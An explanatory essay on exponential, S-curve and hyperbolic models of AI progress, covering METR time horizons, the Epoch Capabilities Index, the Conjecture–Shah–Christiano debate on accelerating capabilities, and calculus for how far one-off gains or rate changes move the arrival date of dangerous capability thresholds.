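# Exponential and S-curve models of AI progress, and how an early acceleration moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities

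## Growth curves, thresholds and measures of AI progress

A growth curve is a formula for how a quantity changes over time. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use growth curves to estimate from past AI systems when later ones will reach a particular ability, such as finishing a month-long software project without help. Most of these forecasts use one of three shapes. In exponential growth, ability rises by the same percentage in each equal period. An S-curve looks much the same at first, then slows and levels off. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

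A common argument about dangerous AI holds that progress compounds, so a small early advance makes the danger arrive much sooner. How much sooner depends on the shape of the growth curve and on what people measure when they call one AI system more capable than another. The choice of measure is harder to settle than the shape of the curve.

### Three equations

Let C stand for the capability level: how able AI systems are, as one number on some chosen scale. The equation for exponential growth is

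dC/dt = kC

The left side is the speed at which C rises, and k is a constant. Capability grows in proportion to its current level, as money does at compound interest. The solution is C = C₀e^(kt), where C₀ is the starting level and t is the time since the start. C has doubled when e^(kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line.

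The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has an extra factor that acts as a brake:

dC/dt = kC(1 − C/L)

L is the ceiling, a level that C approaches and never passes. While C is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential in all but name. As C nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The equation is easier to solve than it looks, because the ratio C/(L − C), the ground covered divided by the ground left, grows exponentially at rate k. Rearranging gives

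C = L / (1 + ((L − C₀)/C₀) · e^(−kt))

The speed kC(1 − C/L) is greatest at the inflection point, C = L/2. The curve steepens up to that point and flattens afterwards.

Hyperbolic growth is the standard superexponential case:

dC/dt = kC^(1+a), with a greater than 0

The percentage growth rate is now kC^a, which rises as C rises. Dividing both sides by C^(1+a) and integrating gives C^(−a) = C₀^(−a) − akt. The right side falls linearly and reaches zero at t = 1/(akC₀^a), when C becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must break down at some point before that date and can only describe the earlier growth.

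All three curves in the table below start at C = 1 with k = 0.693 per year, so the exponential doubles every year. The logistic has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic curve has a = 0.05, which makes each doubling take about 3% less time than the last.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
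| 5 | 32 | 31 | 45 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 661 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 4,967 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 2.4 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 999 | 18 billion |

The highest figure is 13% above the lowest after three years and more than two thousand times the lowest after fifteen. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity shortly before the end of year 29.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 to describe human populations, which Thomas Malthus had described as growing exponentially until hunger or disease limited them. The equation received little attention until 1920, when Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed arrived at the same curve for the population of the United States. They estimated that the population would level off at about 197 million, but it passed that number in the late 1960s.

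Economists then applied the curve to technology. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, and in 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry did the same for new materials and processes displacing old ones. A share can't exceed 100%, so its ceiling is obvious. In 1986 the management consultant Richard Foster drew S-curves for a technology's performance against the engineering effort put into it. Nobody knows the ceiling on performance in advance, and a new method can start a new S-curve where the old one flattens. Claims that AI progress will follow an S-curve are usually about performance, like Foster's.

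### Thresholds and arrival dates

A threshold is the capability level at which a stated danger begins, and the arrival date is when capability first reaches it. On the table's scale, the hyperbolic curve reaches a threshold of 500 after 7.7 years, the exponential after 9.0 and the logistic after 10.0. The hyperbolic and exponential curves reach a threshold of 2,000 after 9.1 and 11.0 years, but the logistic never does because its ceiling is too low.

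Two kinds of event can bring an arrival date forward. A one-off gain is a single jump in the capability level C that doesn't change the law of growth. For example, a new trick might double C overnight, after which C still doubles every year. A rate change is a lasting change in how fast C grows, such as a switch from doubling every twelve months to doubling every nine.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability. On three measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows only five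 attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI also warned that the three accelerating measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and models are easy to train.

### The time horizon

All of this assumes a scale for C. The usual way to measure AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions scored from 0 to 100%. Models score near zero on a new benchmark, but within a year or two newer models score near 100%, and the benchmark is no longer useful for distinguishing good models from better ones.

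In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a longer-lasting measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One in the middle of the range, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a financial testing program run much faster, takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks while being timed, and took the geometric mean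 of the successful times as the length of each task. A geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no successful times.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, with every attempt marked as a success or a failure. The last step fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

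Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. h and β are the values that best fit a given model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is again a logistic curve, but here it relates a single model's success to task length and implies no ceiling on progress over the years.

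On this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period, and Kwa and colleagues thought the pace might have picked up since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

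David Rein, one of the researchers, explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP why they used task length instead of difficulty. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they struggled with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Length reflects the number of steps in a task more closely than difficulty does, so it is a better guide to whether a model can complete it.

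### What a time horizon does not mean

The measure became famous, and people began to read too much into it. In January 2026 one of the main authors set out its limitations in a note for METR (2026).

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. It doesn't measure how long the system can work alone, and a model that succeeds is usually much faster than the person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

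A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task that takes less than two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that even horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. Measuring a horizon at 99% would take around 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, and nobody has that many. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be messier to repair.

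The time horizon figure applies to software and research tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the METR paper, scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. None scored above 8, while they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR also measures task length by the time a newcomer needs. When outside contractors fixed problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI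 are Wrong*, argued that the gap between benchmark results and real work is very large. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's chart, with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies, and found the extrapolated ones 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that may come from differences in how each party defines a task, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the benchmark figure as a measure of what AI can do in everyday work.

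The time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR enlarged the task set to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and some estimates changed substantially, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and one early GPT-4 version's falling by 57%. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The historical margin of error for a single model, about a factor of two in each direction, is wide enough to hide the whole spread between the three curves in year five of the table.

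The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any individual horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, which matters to anyone who wants to set a threshold there. METR's tasks involved no back-and-forth with a human, so METR cannot say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or a person who gets none.

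### The Epoch Capabilities Index and effective compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different route and does without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which stitches many benchmarks into one scale. Each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

score = σ(α · (C − D))

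where α reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's questions is spread. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once: 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in the original paper. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on the same scale, provided that other models link their tests together. Chess ratings compare players who have never met in a similar way.

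The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a constant and dividing α by the same constant. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

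Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Developers can also train towards the popular tests, which inflates the index. Even so, the index tracks the time horizon fairly well. Across models with both measures, a linear relation between capability and the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation.

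Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. The adjustment is needed because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods that need a tenth of the operations that 2023 methods needed. Its effective compute is 10^27 operations in 2023 terms. Researchers have to estimate the efficiency gain by comparing the compute used to train older and newer models of similar ability. Ho and colleagues did this with their capability scale and found faster gains than earlier studies, though broadly in line with them. Because effective compute measures what goes into a model, a threshold stated in effective compute still needs a separate account of what a model trained with that much can do.

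The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale. Between 2023 and 2025, the capability score of the best models rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale of Ho and colleagues. Under their conversion formula, this corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which multiplies by about 7.6 each year. On any one benchmark, the same progress follows an S-curve because scores cannot exceed 100%.

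Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) concludes that there is no good scale for plotting AI capability. Calling progress exponential, or calling a new model a big leap, requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. Every existing measure is a proxy that may exaggerate some differences in real ability and understate others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) supports part of this argument using METR's data. It estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

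The objection weakens claims about arrival dates less than claims about the shape of a curve. If two scales rank AI systems in the same order, a threshold set at the same system on both scales is reached on the same date. The choice of scale changes the apparent shape of the curve and how large an early gain looks.

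## The claim that a small early push brings the danger much closer

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues briefly and bluntly that small early advances matter a great deal. Conjecture, an AI safety company, addressed it to anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and it is unaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Conjecture wrote that, for these readers, speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad", and any argument for doing so should meet a very high standard.

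### Christiano's defence of RLHF

The company was responding to safety researchers whose work had also made AI more capable. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. RLHF is a tool for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, but it also makes models more useful and easier to sell.

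In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF, arguing that RLHF had added little to what AI could do. He said that imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He agreed that RLHF was becoming more valuable over time, but argued that this made it more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway. One reader objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT.

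Christiano extended the point to safety research in general. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, and most of them aren't trying to make it more powerful. Each extra person in the field also adds less than the last. So safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total.

His other argument concerned capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing models could support but nobody has yet drawn out. He expected that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt later. Conjecture answered that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering a new capability, so using one up also pushes the field along the growth curve.

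Conjecture responded to the claim that others would have done the work anyway by arguing that research is not an efficient market. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the rest. Conjecture also argued that even if others would eventually have arrived at RLHF, getting there slightly earlier can have large effects later, and it drew a graph to illustrate this.

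### The graph and its premises

The graph is hypothetical and isn't based on data. It shows two curves of AI capability over time. Both look exponential, and one starts slightly higher. A red line marks the first "lethal" AGI, which Conjecture called a hard deadline for solving alignment. The gap between the curves widens as they rise, and the higher curve reaches the red line much sooner.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

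1. Progress follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach.
2. A small advance made now lifts the curve.
3. The lifted curve keeps its shape.
4. AI becomes lethal at one fixed capability level.
5. Nobody else would have made the same advance soon.

Conjecture concluded that a slight increase in progress now can bring catastrophe significantly earlier.

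The S-curve supports this conclusion only if the field is on the steep early part of the curve and stays there until AI reaches dangerous capabilities. If progress with the current approach levels off first, AI won't reach them until someone finds a new approach. An early gain with the current approach might then make no difference to when they arrive.

A new method speeds up AI progress only if the leading developers can use it. Conjecture itself made this point with the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the company's account, a few hobbyists knew about it for a few years before the large developers adopted it, and the delay slowed progress. On that view, publishing a method can matter more than discovering it.

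The curve keeps its shape only if capability grows at the same percentage rate after the advance as it would have without it. Christiano doubted that it would, and suggested that a year gained now might bring the deadline only half a year closer, because investment and chip production don't speed up to match.

The fixed red line conflicts with another passage in the same post, where Conjecture compared each advance made without solving alignment to a roll of a die, with the odds getting worse as capabilities improve. Under that comparison there is no single deadline, and an early push does harm by making every roll come sooner. The red line also works as a deadline for alignment research only if that research doesn't speed up along with capabilities. If it does, an earlier date gives researchers less time, but they may still finish as much work.

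The last premise is stronger than it sounds, because the two curves are still far apart when the raised one meets the red line. The graph is right only if nobody else makes the same advance before lethal AGI arrives.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the date moves, not that it moves *significantly*, and the argument in the comments was mostly about that word.

### How small the small increase is

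Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the graph's supposedly small increase is large. Measured along the time axis, it puts the raised curve ahead by a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. To produce that lead, one advance would have to equal everything the whole field achieves in that time. Shah thought it would take something like a training method that got GPT-3's performance from the computing power used for GPT-2. He asked for equations with numbers, which he expected would make the problem obvious.

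Another commenter noted that the raised curve is about twice as high as the other when it reaches the red line. If both curves have the same doubling time, the "small" advance doubled AI capability all at once.

The effect looks so dramatic because both readings put the red line close to the starting point. If one doubling takes a third to a half of the remaining time, the red line is only two or three doublings away, at four to eight times the present level. For comparison, the time horizon of leading models doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2 and o3. If the red line were twelve doublings away, the same one-doubling advance would save a twelfth of the remaining time, and an advance of realistic size would save far less.

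The post's reply was that Shah had mistaken the purpose of the graph, which was a quick digital version of a whiteboard sketch, meant as an "intuition pump" to remind people that effects compound. The reply agreed that someone with perfect information would see that the "small" intervention was quite big, but said that nobody has such information at the time. It also said that adding more equations would be a poor use of effort, because nobody has a sufficiently detailed model of how progress works.

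This reply changes the argument. Researchers may well underestimate their own discoveries, and if so they will also underestimate how much sooner those discoveries bring dangerous capabilities. But they would then be misjudging the size of a discovery when they make it, which has nothing to do with compounding.

### A bigger effect later, or an earlier date

A third participant in the thread, who had joined OpenAI, pointed out that the post conflates the claim that a small improvement has a much bigger effect later with the claim that it shortens the time to a given threshold by more than its initial size would suggest. The commenter thought the first claim was obviously true but said the second is false for an exponential curve that is simply moved up.

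The table below shows the difference. Capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the middle column includes a 10% advance at the start.

| Year | Without the advance | With the advance | Gap in capability | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 50 days |
| 5 | 32 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 50 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,126 | 102 | 50 days |
| 15 | 32,768 | 36,045 | 3,277 | 50 days |

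The gap in capability grows more than thirty-thousandfold in fifteen years, but the lead in time stays the same. A gap of 3,277 would be enormous in year 0, but by year 15 the field advances that much in 50 days. The graph is persuasive because readers of an ordinary chart notice the vertical gap between the curves. On a logarithmic chart, the curves would be parallel straight lines.

According to Shah's rule, if capabilities follow dC/dt = kC, how far an advance brings the deadline forward can be estimated without considering compounding. It is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same amount of progress now.

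One defence of the claim is an example about money. Suppose a discovery brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI capabilities, and investment compounds at 20% a year. After ten years the extra money has grown to $12.4 billion. If the discovery came ten years later, it would add only $2 billion, so the total would be lower. Shah asked why the example used dollars, which weren't on the graph, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount now and later.

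His second question matters more. Suppose total investment starts at $50 billion, so that the discovery adds 4%. At 20% annual growth, the field would have added that 4% anyway in about eleven weeks, so investment stays eleven weeks ahead of schedule. After ten years, the total without the discovery is about $310 billion. If a discovery made then adds 4% too, it also moves investment forward eleven weeks, so being early has no advantage. If it adds only $2 billion, it moves investment forward only 13 days. An early discovery therefore does count for more if discoveries come in fixed amounts while the field grows, but its gain stays at eleven weeks.

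The commenter who had separated the two claims thought the second might still hold on some other curve, such as a hyperbolic one. Shah was unhappy with still considering a claim after the argument for it had failed, and the commenter accepted that the graph was no evidence for the claim.

### When somebody else would have made the advance

Conjecture's claim about discoveries that others would have made eventually is even weaker. Suppose again that capability doubles every year, and that one team finds a method that doubles it once more, overnight. Without that team, a second team would have found the same method a year later. On a plain exponential, the early discovery makes AI twice as capable as it would otherwise have been during that year. After that, capability is the same as it would have been anyway, so the levels reached after that year arrive no sooner.

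On a hyperbolic curve, some of the lead remains because a more capable field also grows at a faster percentage rate. With a = 0.05, as in the earlier table of curves, the field grows about 3.5% faster during the extra year, so later thresholds arrive about twelve days earlier. That is a small shift, given that the world's AI capability doubled a year ahead of schedule, though stronger feedback would leave a larger lead.

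For a slightly earlier discovery to have large downstream effects, something that lasts must happen in the meantime. One such mechanism was described in defence of the claims about chain-of-thought prompting. On this account, the technique made models visibly more impressive and more useful to customers, which drew attention and investment into the field. If the extra money stays and the field grows faster from then on, the time saved does increase with the distance to the threshold. Cutting the doubling time from twelve months to eleven saves two months if the threshold is two doublings away and ten months if it is ten. This is a much better argument than the graph, whose raised curve keeps its old growth rate, but it requires evidence that a particular discovery drew in money that would otherwise have stayed away.

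The paper suggests another lasting effect, on the direction of the field. In its account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 led researchers to settle on large, general-purpose language models by drawing attention to how much models improve when developers make them bigger. This outcome may not have been inevitable, since researchers could have built on symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules, or divided problems among small neural networks.

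If that is right, an early advance can put the field on a curve with a different growth rate and ceiling, which could make dangerous capabilities arrive much sooner or much later. But few advances change the curve in this way, and the argument gives no reason to expect it from an ordinary improvement to an existing method.

### Many small pushes

Conjecture also objected to safety researchers excusing their own small contributions to speeding up AI. It argued that if they all reasoned that a little acceleration hardly matters, the accelerations would quickly add up.

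Small advances would add up. If capability doubles every year, ten separate 10% advances bring every later threshold forward by about 500 days, ten times the effect of one. The objection is strongest when the people who would have done the work anyway are safety researchers making the same excuse, because each can point to the rest even though all of them could hold back together. It is weaker when those people are commercial developers, who would carry on regardless.

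The total acceleration depends on how much safety research advances capabilities. One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* roughly estimated that safety researchers might be 1% to 10% of all AI researchers. If they ignored the side effects of their projects, each might advance capabilities about a tenth as much as someone working on capabilities directly. Their contribution would then equal 0.1% to 1% of the field's effort. If progress is proportional to effort, that is between four days and five weeks of progress over ten years.

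The commenter thought that many people in AI safety would replace the tenth with something nearer to 100%, which raises the range to between five weeks and a year. For alignment work they consider good, these people often seem to put the figure at more like ten times that of direct capabilities research. The commenter regarded this as the most substantive disagreement in the debate, and it does not depend on the shape of a growth curve. All the figures would also shrink by more than two-thirds if, as the commenter guessed, research supplies less than 30% of what is bringing AGI closer, and better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people provide the rest.

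### Incentives

Conjecture's last argument was that investors, journals and the press reward capabilities work far more than alignment work, so people will find plausible reasons for capabilities work sooner than they find the flaws in those reasons. It added that any one group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else, so somebody will probably do so too often. Conjecture therefore wanted the case for any such work to be overwhelming. *In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply from April 2023, argued that restraint also carries catastrophic risks, much as putting out every small forest fire makes extremely large ones more likely.

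Shah didn't recognise the incentives that Conjecture described. Safety researchers he knew were more likely to feel uneasy about contributing to a disaster, and their friends and colleagues looked down on capabilities work. Hardly anyone had made much effort to persuade them to advance capabilities. He could list only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else, while others had written at length in favour of slowing down.

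The authors answered that safety researchers live in the same world as everyone else, and that many of them work at companies building advanced AI. Shah said he would have accepted a narrower warning that researchers in communities that admire capabilities work should worry about being biased in its favour.

Such a bias is a good reason to check an argument twice, but it doesn't affect how far a given advance moves the arrival date. It is also hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody else would have made the advance soon. If money and prestige draw so many people into capabilities work, somebody else probably will make it, as Christiano said. Conjecture could reply that incentives draw people towards whatever is already fashionable and leave good ideas unused. That was plausible before ChatGPT, but it is less plausible now that some of the world's largest companies are competing to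 build the best model, since Conjecture expected heavy competition to make research more efficient.

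## How far a one-off gain or a faster rate moves the date

Under Shah's rule for exponential growth, an advance brings the deadline forward by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. A few lines of calculus prove that the rule also holds for S-curves and hyperbolic curves. The number of days the deadline moves still varies a lot from curve to curve, and a lasting change in the rate of progress follows a different rule.

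### The general result

Suppose the speed of progress depends only on the current capability level:

dC/dt = f(C)

Here f can be any positive function. It is kC for exponential growth, kC(1 − C/L) for a logistic curve and kC^(1+a) for a hyperbolic one. Rearranged, the equation reads dt = dC/f(C), which is the time the field needs to cover a tiny step dC. Adding up the steps from the present level C₀ to a threshold T gives the wait:

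wait = ∫ dx/f(x), from C₀ to T

Now let a one-off gain lift capability overnight from C₀ to C₀ + δ. The new wait is the same integral, but it starts at C₀ + δ. Subtracting the new wait from the old one leaves

time gained = ∫ dx/f(x), from C₀ to C₀ + δ

The time gained is how long the field would have taken to get from C₀ to C₀ + δ unaided. It doesn't depend on the threshold T, so it is the same for a threshold just ahead as for one a million times higher.

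Suppose a walker's pace depends only on how steep the road is, and a helicopter carries the walker instantly over the first mile. The walker then reaches every later village earlier by however long that mile would have taken on foot. Hills further on don't change the time saved, because the walker has to climb them either way.

The capability gap between the curves with and without the gain is roughly the time gained multiplied by the field's current rate of progress. On a logistic curve, the gap therefore widens until about the inflection point and then narrows as both curves approach the same ceiling.

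For a small gain, the integral is close to δ/f(C₀), the size of the gain divided by the field's speed when the gain arrives. An early gain therefore moves the date more than a late one only if the field's speed grows faster than the size of the gains.

The result needs two conditions. First, the threshold must lie above C₀ + δ. If the jump overshoots it, the danger arrives at once, and the time gained is the whole remaining wait. Second, after the jump, the field must progress at the rate f(C) gives for its new level. Past data can't confirm this, because any steadily rising curve fits dC/dt = f(C) for some f. The second condition fails if the rate also depends on chips or money and the jump doesn't make those arrive sooner, in which case part of the lead can disappear.

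### Exponential growth

With f(C) = kC, the integral is ln((C₀ + δ)/C₀)/k. If the gain is a fraction ε of the current level, this becomes

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + ε)

A 10% gain is 0.1375 of a doubling. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months, while METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table uses both figures as illustrations.

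| One-off gain | Time gained, doubling every 7 months | Time gained, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 1.6 days |
| 10% | 29 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 23 months | 12 months |

A one-off gain of a given percentage saves less time when a field is growing faster. A field that doubles every seven months grows about 10% a month, so a 10% gain saves about a month. If the field doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 21% a month, and the same gain saves about two weeks.

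At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-off 10% gain moves the threshold date 15 days earlier, whether the gain comes ten years or ten weeks before the threshold.

### S-curves

With f(C) = kC(1 − C/L), the integral has two parts. Writing p for the current level as a share of the ceiling, and "early doubling time" for the doubling time far below the ceiling,

time gained = early doubling time × [log₂(1 + ε) + log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p(1 + ε)))]

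The first term is the exponential result. The second is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as the gain brings capability closer to the ceiling. The table shows a gain of 10% of the current level and a fixed gain of 1% of the ceiling. The early doubling time is 3.6 months.

| Level when the gain comes | Gain of 10% of the current level | Gain of 1% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
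| 1% of the ceiling | 15 days | 3.7 months |
| 10% | 17 days | 17 days |
| 50% | 1.0 months | 6 days |
| 80% | 3.1 months | 10 days |
| 90% | 12.5 months | 18 days |

A gain of a given percentage saves the least time when it comes early. A 10% improvement would have taken the field two weeks at 1% of the ceiling, but three months at 80%, where progress has slowed. People who say that early gains matter most usually have the opposite in mind.

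Gains of fixed size behave differently. Near the bottom of the curve, a gain of 1% of the ceiling is a whole doubling and saves 3.7 months. The same gain saves the least time at the inflection point, where progress is fastest, and saves more again after that. So whether early advances count for more or less than later ones depends on whether advances come as percentages or as fixed amounts.

A one-off gain can't bring a threshold above the ceiling within reach unless it raises the ceiling, which changes the law of growth itself. Suppose capability starts at 1% of the ceiling, again with an early doubling time of 3.6 months, and a discovery raises the ceiling by 10%. A threshold at 10% of the old ceiling arrives only a day or so sooner. One at 95% of the old ceiling arrives after about 34 months instead of 39. A threshold 5% above the old ceiling, previously out of reach, arrives after about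 40 months.

### Hyperbolic growth

With f(C) = kC^(1+a), let R be the time left until the curve reaches infinity. The integral gives

time gained = R × (1 − (1 + ε)^(−a))

When a = 1, a 10% gain shortens the time left by 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%. The next table shows a curve of this kind that starts at 1 and reaches infinity after ten years.

| Threshold | Arrival without the gain | Arrival with a 10% gain at the start | Time gained |
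|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 years | 4.09 years | 0.91 years |
| 10 | 9.00 years | 8.09 years | 0.91 years |
| 1,000 | 9.99 years | 9.08 years | 0.91 years |

The time gained is again the same for every threshold, but on this curve it depends on when the gain comes. A 10% gain saves eleven months if it comes ten years before the end and 33 days if it comes one year before. The earlier gain saves more time because the field is then growing by only about 10% a year, so a 10% gain is nearly a year's work. Nine years later, the field is growing by 100% a year and would make the same gain in about a month.

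One commenter on the Conjecture post suspected that a hyperbolic curve might support the claim about early gains, and it does support part of it. On such a curve, a given percentage gain brings the date forward by more days if it comes early than if it comes late. But it never brings the date forward by more than the time the field would have needed to make the same gain at that point. An early 10% gain is therefore large from the start when measured in time, even though the percentage is small.

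The effect also depends on how strong the feedback is. With a = 0.05, the value in the first table of growth curves, a 10% gain at the start moves the date 50 days earlier, almost the same as on an exponential that doubles every year. The same gain in year 20 moves it 15 days earlier.

### A lasting change of rate

A rate change multiplies the speed of progress at every level. If research becomes 10% faster for good, f(C) becomes 1.1 × f(C), and the whole wait shrinks by a factor of 1.1. In general, if progress speeds up by a fraction r,

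time gained = wait × r/(1 + r)

This formula includes the wait, so the time gained grows with the distance to the threshold. The formula holds for any f. The table compares the two kinds of change on an exponential curve that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Distance to threshold | Wait without either change | Saved by a one-off 10% gain | Saved by 10% faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 3.6 months | 15 days | 10 days |
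| 2 doublings | 7.2 months | 15 days | 20 days |
| 6 doublings | 21.6 months | 15 days | 2.0 months |
| 12 doublings | 43.2 months | 15 days | 3.9 months |
| 24 doublings | 86.4 months | 15 days | 7.9 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The one-off gain and the faster rate save the same amount of time when the threshold is about one and a half doublings away. For more distant thresholds the faster rate saves more, and its advantage grows with the distance. The intuition that small early changes have huge later effects is largely correct for rate changes, but it doesn't hold for one-off gains.

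On a hyperbolic curve with a = 1, a one-off 10% gain and a permanent 10% speed-up both cut the wait for a distant threshold by about 9.1%. This is because the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so a 10% higher level also means 10% faster percentage growth. Anyone who expects a one-off gain to have the same effect as a faster rate is assuming feedback of about this strength.

A temporary speed-up, like a one-off gain, brings later thresholds forward by a fixed amount. If the field moves 10% faster for a year and then returns to its old speed, it covers 13.2 months of ordinary progress in twelve months, so every later threshold arrives 1.2 months sooner, on any curve. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-off 10% gain brings thresholds forward by about as much as five months of research at a 10% higher speed.

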